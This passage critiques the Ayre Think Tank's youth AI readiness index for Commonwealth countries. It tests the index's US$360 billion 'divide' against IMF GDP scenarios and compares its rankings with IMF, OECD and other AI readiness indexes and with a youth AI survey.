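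At least 90% of the claimed US$360 billion divide comes from the size of the economies above the line, and at most 10% from their larger gains from AI relative to GDP. If the 41 countries below the line gained 3.15% of GDP from AI, as Canada does, their total gain would rise from US$29.2 billion to at most US$63 billion, and the divide would still be about US$326 billion.

Britain, India, Canada and Australia alone account for roughly 85% of the upper group's gain. This produces some strange results when a country crosses the benchmark:

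- If Ghana raised its score by 1.8 points and passed, its US$1.66 billion would move to the upper group and the divide would grow to US$363 billion.
- If India's score fell below 53, its US$79.1 billion would move to the lower group and the divide would shrink to about US$202 billion.

A measure of inequality should not improve by 44% because 382 million young people became less ready for AI.

Percentages of GDP give a fairer comparison. The upper group, with a total GDP of about US$14 trillion, gains about 2.8%, while the lower group, with about US$1.7 trillion, gains about 1.7%. That gap of roughly one percentage point is less striking than the US$360 billion figure, but it is real and worth reporting.

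The totals also suggest that exactly one of Malaysia, Pakistan and Bangladesh is among the three unidentified countries above the benchmark. Each would gain roughly US$8 billion to US$9 billion. If all three had missed the benchmark, they would account for about US$25 billion of the lower group's US$29.2 billion, leaving too little for Ghana, Cameroon, Kenya, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Uganda, which would need about US$8 billion between them. If two of the three had met it, the lower group's total would be several billion dollars too small. Malaysia is the most likely to have met it, since the IMF scores it 0.63 for preparedness, compared with 0.38 for Bangladesh and 0.37 for Pakistan.

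### How the wording changed

According to EconoTimes, the think tank's report page calls the lower group's total an "illustrative economic opportunity" based on IMF scenarios. That is a fair description. The headline of Ayre Think Tank's global release is much stronger, warning of a widening divide "between rich and poor nations", although India and Nigeria are in the upper group.

Some national coverage went further and presented the gain as dependent on readiness. A Mauritian article on allAfrica says that better preparation for AI could add US$234 million to GDP. An RNA News headline puts Rwanda's gain at US$237 million "if it capitalises on AI revolution", and The Tribune says the Bahamian gain depends on the country fully harnessing AI. A minister could easily conclude from such coverage that a youth training programme would earn the country that money.

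The IMF rates do not support this reading, because they hold preparedness constant. Cerutti and colleagues modelled better preparedness separately, using only the high productivity assumption. They raised each emerging and low-income group to the level of its best-prepared member, which for Mauritius's group lifts the index from 0.38 to 0.48, or about 26%. If the GDP gain rose in proportion, Mauritius would add about US$93 million to its optimistic estimate of US$355 million. Raising the index that far would take improvements in infrastructure, institutions and regulation as well as skills.

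The paper also has a worse scenario, in which low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only half the access to AI, perhaps because of export controls on chips. Their GDP gains would then shrink by about one percentage point on average. The think tank's three scenarios do not include this risk.

After the figures reached local newspapers, a technology provider in the Bahamas argued in The Tribune's *‘Correct use’ of AI can boost Bahamas economy by $750m* (2026) that the country could gain between US$500 million and US$750 million. That is 3.2% to 4.7% of Bahamian GDP, almost exactly the range between the midpoint and the high scenario for advanced economies, which makes the estimate more plausible than it may seem.

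Gibson's article gives South Africa's moderate figure, $9.184 billion, as "$9,184-billion", with a comma as the decimal mark. Readers elsewhere could take this for nine trillion dollars.

### The case for publishing a figure

Finance ministers have to compare AI training with roads and hospitals. A sum of money helps them do that in a way that a readiness score of 38.1 does not. An estimate of US$237 million for Rwanda at least suggests that a US$1 billion programme there would be hard to justify. The think tank also used an existing published model, applied the same method to every country and gave a range.

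Other research supports the broader warning that AI may help rich countries more. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) combined scores for each occupation's exposure to AI with employment data from 141 countries. High-income countries were substantially more exposed than low-income ones, and Europe and Central Asia were 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. The exposure estimates also predicted how widely people in each country use AI, as measured by data from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, used a different method to study 56 economies and 16 industries, and also found that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run.

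Murugan points out that a country whose workers send money home from abroad is also exposed to AI's effect on jobs in the countries where they work. Murugan's example is Tajikistan, where money sent from Russia is worth 37% of GDP. Among small Commonwealth states, Tonga and Samoa rely heavily on money from relatives in New Zealand and Australia, so a single rate for the "rest of the world" may miss much of AI's effect on them.

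These studies justify warning about unequal gains, but not presenting US$360 billion as the cost of poor youth readiness. The think tank could have made its point better by publishing each country's gain as a percentage of GDP and an estimate of the additional gain expected from better preparation.

### Other estimates of AI's effect on GDP

The IMF's range is wide, but other economists' estimates differ by even more. Cerutti and colleagues derived their low and high scenarios from earlier simulations for Britain and compared them with two estimates for rich economies, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both estimates are products of the same few quantities, so the sources of the difference between them are easy to identify.

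| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total costs | about 57% | about 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from multiplying smaller differences in the assumptions. Aghion and Bunel's number is three times as high on the first line, about twice as high on the second and one and a half times as high on the third. Both estimates rely on experiments with AI tools from about 2023. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which makes Acemoglu's assumption that only a fifth of tasks are exposed look too low, but it is still unclear how quickly businesses will find them worth using.

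More recent forecasts fall between the two. *The economic impact of AI*, a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, forecasts in its central case that AI will raise US productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade. The midpoint of the IMF paper's US results is a 3.6% rise in GDP. Productivity and GDP are not identical measures, but the similar figures suggest that the think tank's choice of the midpoint was reasonable. The uncertainty grows over a longer period. Oxford Economics estimates that the GDP of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, could be anywhere from 8% higher to 4% lower by 2060.

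The IMF has published a much higher figure for Africa than the ones the think tank used. *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa’s GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (Paul, 2026) reports that AI could raise the region's GDP by nearly 4% within a decade if governments deal with gaps in power, internet access and data infrastructure. For Rwanda, 4% would be about US$650 million, almost three times the moderate estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one assumes that governments fix these gaps.

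The IMF's newest global scenarios are more cautious. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, models three paths for AI. 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the results:

- With strong returns, AI raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years. World GDP is 0.6% above the IMF's main forecast by 2029 and eventually almost 1% above it.
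- With bottlenecks in the supply of hardware, the gain by 2029 is only 0.2%.
- If AI disappoints investors and US shares fall by 20%, world GDP is 1.1% below the main forecast by 2028.

The best of these looks worse than even the low scenario in the 2025 paper, which raises world GDP by 1.3%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The main forecast presumably already includes some of the benefits of the AI boom, while the 2025 paper compares a world with AI's productivity gains to one without them. More importantly, one of the new scenarios is negative, whereas every country still gains in the think tank's conservative case. Governments therefore can't use that case to estimate what a crash in AI investment could cost them.

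The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes estimates of AI's effect on productivity that range from modest to transformative. None of the think tank's scenarios covers the transformative end, since even the optimistic one adds less than half a percentage point a year to growth in any Commonwealth country. If AI systems do most intellectual work within the decade, the gains could be many times larger, and a country's share of them might depend less on its young people's spreadsheet skills than on who owns the systems.

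## How the ranking compares with other evidence on AI readiness

The Ayre Index can be compared with country rankings on AI that other organisations have published for years, but those rankings often disagree with one another, and none of the best-known ones is about young people.

### Seven indexes that often disagree

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati compared seven leading indexes of AI readiness and governance in *Are We Ready for AI?*, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026. For each pair of indexes, he calculated the correlation between their scores for the countries that appear in both, with 100% as the maximum.

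The average correlation between five established indexes was 0.47. Adding two newer indexes on AI governance and rights lowered it to 0.33. Even at 0.47, one index accounts for only about 22% of the variation in another (0.47 squared).

The table shows the ranks of India and Britain, as given in the November 2025 version of *Are We Ready for AI?*

| Index | Main subject | Countries covered | India's rank | Britain's rank |
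|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Vibrancy | Research and AI models | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| Tortoise Media | Companies, talent and investment | 83 | 10 | 4 |
| OECD Going Digital | Digital technology across society | 44 | 25 | 15 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Human rights | 138 | 25 | 4 |
| AGILE | AI governance | 40 | 34 | 5 |
| Oxford Insights | Government's ability to use AI | 183 | 45 | 5 |
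| IMF AI Preparedness | The whole economy | 174 | 65 | 12 |

India's ranks differ by up to 61 places across the lists, while Britain's differ by no more than 12. Because the lists vary in length, India's worst result relative to the number of countries ranked is 34th out of 40 for governance, rather than 65th out of 174 for preparedness. India does best on the lists that give the most weight to the total amount of research and the number of skilled people.

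The indexes agree more than the averages suggest. The correlation is 93% between the Oxford and IMF indexes and 88% between Tortoise's and Stanford's. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing indexes that measure different things. The fall from 47% to 33% implies that the 11 pairs involving a newer index average only about 20%, which is unsurprising when one index measures human rights protections and another measures start-ups. Several indexes also cover mainly rich countries, and correlations tend to be lower among similar countries.

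The indexes' different subjects don't fully explain why their results differ. When Levy Yeyati compared only the parts that cover innovation and research, the average correlation was still just 58%.

### Do the same problems affect the Ayre Index?

Levy Yeyati blames five problems for the disagreement: confused definitions, gaps in the data, time lags, insensitivity to context and a poor match with the changes that AI requires. He warns that the last may lead countries to "invest for the index" instead of building real capability.

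The Ayre Index is fairly well defined. It measures how well placed one age group is to benefit from AI, which is much clearer than measuring whether a country is ready. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of economic and technical preparedness from those about governance, ethics and rights, and the Ayre Index belongs in the first group. But it combines measures that don't necessarily go together, such as having a 4G signal and hoping to use AI next year. Levy Yeyati also distinguishes the capacity to adopt AI from the capacity to adapt to the disruption it causes, and the five named components are nearly all about adoption. A young bookkeeper whose job disappears needs retraining and perhaps unemployment benefits, and no named component clearly covers either.

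Missing data is the index's most serious problem, as the blanks for Mauritius and the Bahamas showed. The think tank's data-gap score shows the gaps but does not fill them. Education is especially hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls data on AI education "fragmented and lagging", and much of its own analysis uses figures on computer science teaching instead. A small think tank is unlikely to have found good data on AI teaching for 56 countries.

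At least some of the scores rest on old data. If the figures on young people's expectations come from the UNDP poll, the interviews were nearly two years old when the index appeared. Such a delay matters more for AI use, which can change a great deal in a year, than for electricity. The dates of most indicators were not found, so it is unclear how much of the index is out of date.

The criticism that the ranking ignores context is only partly fair. The think tank applies one benchmark to Singapore and Malawi, and its five priorities are the same for South Africa and Rwanda. However, it counts 4G coverage and the price of mobile data, which suit countries where most people go online by phone. Levy Yeyati mainly criticizes indexes that measure patents, formal research spending and published strategies, and so miss successes like Kenya's mobile money. A ranking also needs common measures to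 show, for example, that young Malawians have worse access than young Singaporeans.

It is too early to know whether any government will invest to improve its score on this index. Levy Yeyati's best example of a government pursuing a higher ranking is Saudi Arabia, whose national strategy aims to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. His suggestion that good scores encouraged the European Union to regulate AI is less convincing, since the EU was regulating technology heavily long before such indexes existed.

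Publishing a strategy would do little to raise a country's score in the Ayre Index, because none of the index's named components covers strategies. A survey with favourable results might do more. Suppose the index has five equal components and ignores blanks, and a country averages 45 out of 100 on four of them but has no data on motivation and confidence. If a new survey then produced a score of 93 for motivation and confidence, the same as Fiji's, the country's overall score would rise from 45 to 54.6, and it would meet the benchmark without training anyone. The real formula may prevent this, but nobody can check unless the think tank publishes it.

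### The OECD and IMF indexes

The OECD.AI Index and the IMF's AI Preparedness Index are two of the most useful comparisons. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, released its index on 19 February 2026. This index is separate from the Going Digital index in Levy Yeyati's study.

The five components follow the recommendations that the OECD makes to governments, as OECD lists them:

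- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
- shaping governance and policy for AI
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation for trustworthy AI

The technical paper, OECD (2026), names the people who did the work, describes 28 indicators and explains how the organisation fills in missing values, rescales the data and weights it. According to a Ukrainian summary, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), the paper gives results for 2023 and 2024 and tests how sensitive they are to the choice of method. A similar test of the Ayre Index could show whether Nigeria's pass depends on a particular set of weights.

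The OECD's process also has a weakness, because the countries being assessed could comment on the method and results. OECD staff presented both five times to a working party that includes officials from member governments. This probably caught some errors, but it may also have discouraged staff from using measures that would make member countries look bad.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers far more countries, assessing 174 as of 2023 using official data and surveys from eight institutions. Its four parts are digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each part appears to contribute up to 0.25 to a total score between 0 and 1. The exam-coaching site Khan Global Studies reproduces India's four contributions as 0.11, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15, which add up to its score of 0.49.

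| | Ayre Index | OECD.AI Index | IMF AI Preparedness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 56 | 38 | 174 |
| Main parts | Five known components | Five policy areas | Four areas |
| People covered | Ages 15 to 29, with some evidence on all ages | All ages | All ages |
| Year of results | 2026, from data of various dates | 2023 and 2024 | 2023 |
| Purpose | Ranking countries | Tracking how governments carry out OECD recommendations | Assessing preparedness for AI |

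Neither the OECD nor the IMF includes a separate component for young people. The closest components, on skills and work, also cover workers in their fifties. The Ayre Index therefore fills a gap, particularly for the small and poor countries that the OECD leaves out. Only four Commonwealth members (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) belong to the OECD.

The OECD and the IMF are also more modest about their results. The OECD says its index is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure overall AI readiness. The IMF acknowledged that "measuring preparedness is challenging" when it released its scores, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption Report*.

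### Eight countries in two rankings

The table compares the Ayre Index with the IMF's for eight Commonwealth countries. Most of the IMF scores come from Mr Branding (2024), a blog that reproduced the IMF's table. India's comes from INDIAai's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. A blog is a weak source, but its scores for Britain and the United States match those in Levy Yeyati's study. Cyprus is not in the blog's top 28, so its score is at most 0.65, but as an advanced economy it almost certainly outscores India.

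| Country | Rank in the Ayre Index | IMF score | Order among these eight, Ayre | Order among these eight, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Malta | 2 | 0.66 | 2 | 6 |
| Australia | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3= |
| Britain | 4 | 0.73 | 4 | 3= |
| Canada | 5 | 0.71 | 5 | 5 |
| Cyprus | 7 | 0.65 or lower | 6 | 7 |
| New Zealand | 9 | 0.75 | 7 | 2 |
| India | 11 | 0.49 | 8 | 8 |

The rank correlation between the Ayre Index and the IMF's ranking is only about 0.5, but Malta and New Zealand account for nearly all of the disagreement. Without them, the two orders are the same except that the IMF ranks Australia and Britain equal. This is reassuring for the Ayre Index, although these are mostly rich, well-documented countries, where an index is least likely to be wrong.

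New Zealand ranks second among the eight in the IMF's index but seventh in the Ayre Index. Half of the IMF's score comes from innovation, economic integration, regulation and ethics, and none of the five named Ayre components covers those subjects. New Zealand regularly does very well in comparisons of how honestly and competently countries are run. World Bank researchers also list it among 24 countries that score better on the IMF's index than the complexity of their economies would predict. Good regulation may help a country adopt AI safely, but it doesn't teach young people how to use AI.

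Malta's case is the reverse. Its small research sector should hurt it more in the IMF's index than in one about young people's access and skills. It may also benefit from better data. Malta and Cyprus are the only Commonwealth members in the European Union, whose statistics office regularly surveys digital skills in every member state and now asks about generative AI too. If the think tank used those surveys, Malta would have data where New Zealand may have gaps. Malta's data-gap score would help test this, but it was not found.

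India comes last of the eight in both lists, but for partly different reasons. The think tank names digital infrastructure as a strength, while the IMF gives India only 0.11 out of a possible 0.25 for it. Both assessments could be right, because India has widespread 4G and cheap data, which the think tank emphasises, but fewer fixed connections and personal devices per head than rich countries. The IMF's data is also about three years older than the Ayre Index.

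India's IMF rank also shows that a difference of a few places can mean little. INDIAai reports the rank as 72nd and Levy Yeyati reports it as 65th, though both give India's score as 0.49.

Comparing Bangladesh and Sri Lanka would be a good test of whether the UNDP poll distorted the Ayre Index. The IMF gives Sri Lanka 0.43 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to INDIAai, but of the two, UNDP polled only Bangladesh. If Bangladesh scored well above Sri Lanka in the Ayre Index, mostly because of the components on use and motivation, that would strengthen the suspicion that the poll distorted the index. Neither country's readiness score appeared in the coverage.

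### Preparedness and use

A country can be well prepared for AI and still not use it much. Etzioni reports in *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise* that the United States ranks third in the IMF's index but 24th for the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3% in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, and Singapore was second with 61%.

Both measured use and other indexes therefore support Singapore's first place in the Ayre Index. The American result is a reason for caution about the other countries' rankings, because networks, schools and laws make it possible to use AI, but people also need a reason to use it. The usage figures cover adults of all ages, so they can't show whether young people in each country follow the same pattern.

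### What young people report

The Youth AI Survey 2026 is the most direct recent evidence. Restless Development and its two partner universities collected 1,864 responses from more than 65 countries. Eight of the 11 countries with the most responses are in the Commonwealth: Britain, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia.

Restless Development reports that about two-thirds of respondents used AI every day and a fifth used it weekly. A small minority said they never knowingly used it. Learning skills was the most common purpose in both towns and the countryside, and academic work was also a major use. Few used AI to earn money.

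Many respondents from lower-income countries used AI frequently and were optimistic about it, but many also described serious obstacles. The cost of internet access was a barrier in nearly every country. In Britain, by contrast, personal ethics was a common reason for not using AI. British respondents also reported the smallest effect of AI on finding work and earning income, and those in India and Tanzania the largest.

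Britain is the only high-income country among the 11, so any comparison between rich and poor countries depends heavily on the British respondents. Young Canadians or Singaporeans might have answered differently.

The findings do not closely match the Ayre Index. Respondents in Kenya and Tanzania used AI widely and for many purposes, while those in India used it less. Yet India ranks 11th in the index and Kenya 22nd. This could mean that the think tank overrates India, but the survey is too weak to show it. Even if every response had come from those 11 countries, the average would be only 169 per country.

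The choice of respondents is a bigger problem than their number. The sources consulted do not describe how the researchers recruited them. Most lived in cities and had finished secondary school or university, so they were much better off than the typical young person in Uganda or Sierra Leone.

A survey that over-represents urban, educated young people can greatly overstate AI use. Suppose this group makes up 20% of a country's young people, and 70% of them use AI daily, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true national rate is 22%. If the group makes up 90% of respondents, the survey's estimate will be 64%. A sample ten times larger with the same mix would be no closer to 22%.

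The survey therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of young Kenyans use AI, or to rank countries. It is better evidence about why people use AI and what stops them. Its finding on cost is especially believable because the sample's bias would tend to understate the problem. If educated city dwellers find the internet expensive, poorer people in villages very likely find it even harder to afford.

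Some other findings raise doubts about the Ayre Index's component for motivation and confidence. Young men rated their own AI expertise more highly than young women did, which may reflect real skill or just greater self-assurance. Daily users were the most worried about AI's risks, including misinformation and the power of AI companies. If the think tank counts worry as a lack of confidence, it could give lower scores to the people who know AI best.

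The survey's public repository entry, *Work, study and leisure in the age of Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists its funding sources as a UK government science fund and a research project paid for by UK Research and Innovation.

### Are rankings worth having?

The best argument for rankings is that people pay attention to them. Many newspapers reported their own country's place in the Ayre Index within days, but few would have reported that a think tank had compiled 102 indicators. Malawi's government responded publicly to coming last. Even the IMF's index, which comes with detailed component scores, reached many readers as a rank.

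The attention a ranking attracts can lead to reform. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to start and run a company, and India's government made a higher rank a national goal. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, partly by simplifying building permits and bankruptcy procedures. Some of those changes helped businesses, but critics argued that the government concentrated on Delhi and Mumbai because the World Bank collected its Indian data there.

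The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* report in 2021 after investigations into irregularities in the data, including changes that improved China's position. This happened at an institution with hundreds of economists and published methods, so a private think tank with unnamed researchers needs outside checks even more.

Rankings can also expose missing data. A government may not care that it has never surveyed young people's digital skills until a low rank makes the gap embarrassing. The Ayre Think Tank's data-gap scores are well suited to this because they show that the Bahamas lacks evidence on most of the measures. A new survey there would be useful even if the government commissioned it only to improve its rank, as long as the sample was representative. None of the coverage reports that a government has promised such a survey.

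The case against rankings is that they hide the information a government needs to act. A minister who learns that Rwanda came 47th still does not know whether to buy computers, train teachers or subsidise data. The component scores would be much more helpful, but the press rarely reports them. A country's rank can also fall because other countries improved, so it is a poor way to judge whether a policy worked.

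Levy Yeyati proposes keeping a composite index as a starting point and adding a scorecard that adapts to each country. In the November 2025 version, the scorecard covers the same foundations for every country, such as infrastructure and skills, and each country then chooses extra modules that match its priorities. Malawi might choose farming and rural services, while Singapore might choose research. The scorecard would not rank countries on these modules, so they would have less reason to aim for a higher rank.

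However, governments could choose the modules they expect to do well on. His plan to consult businesses and civil society on the choice would help, but only where those groups are free to object. The common foundations would still need reliable data on what young people can do with AI, which most Commonwealth countries have not yet collected.
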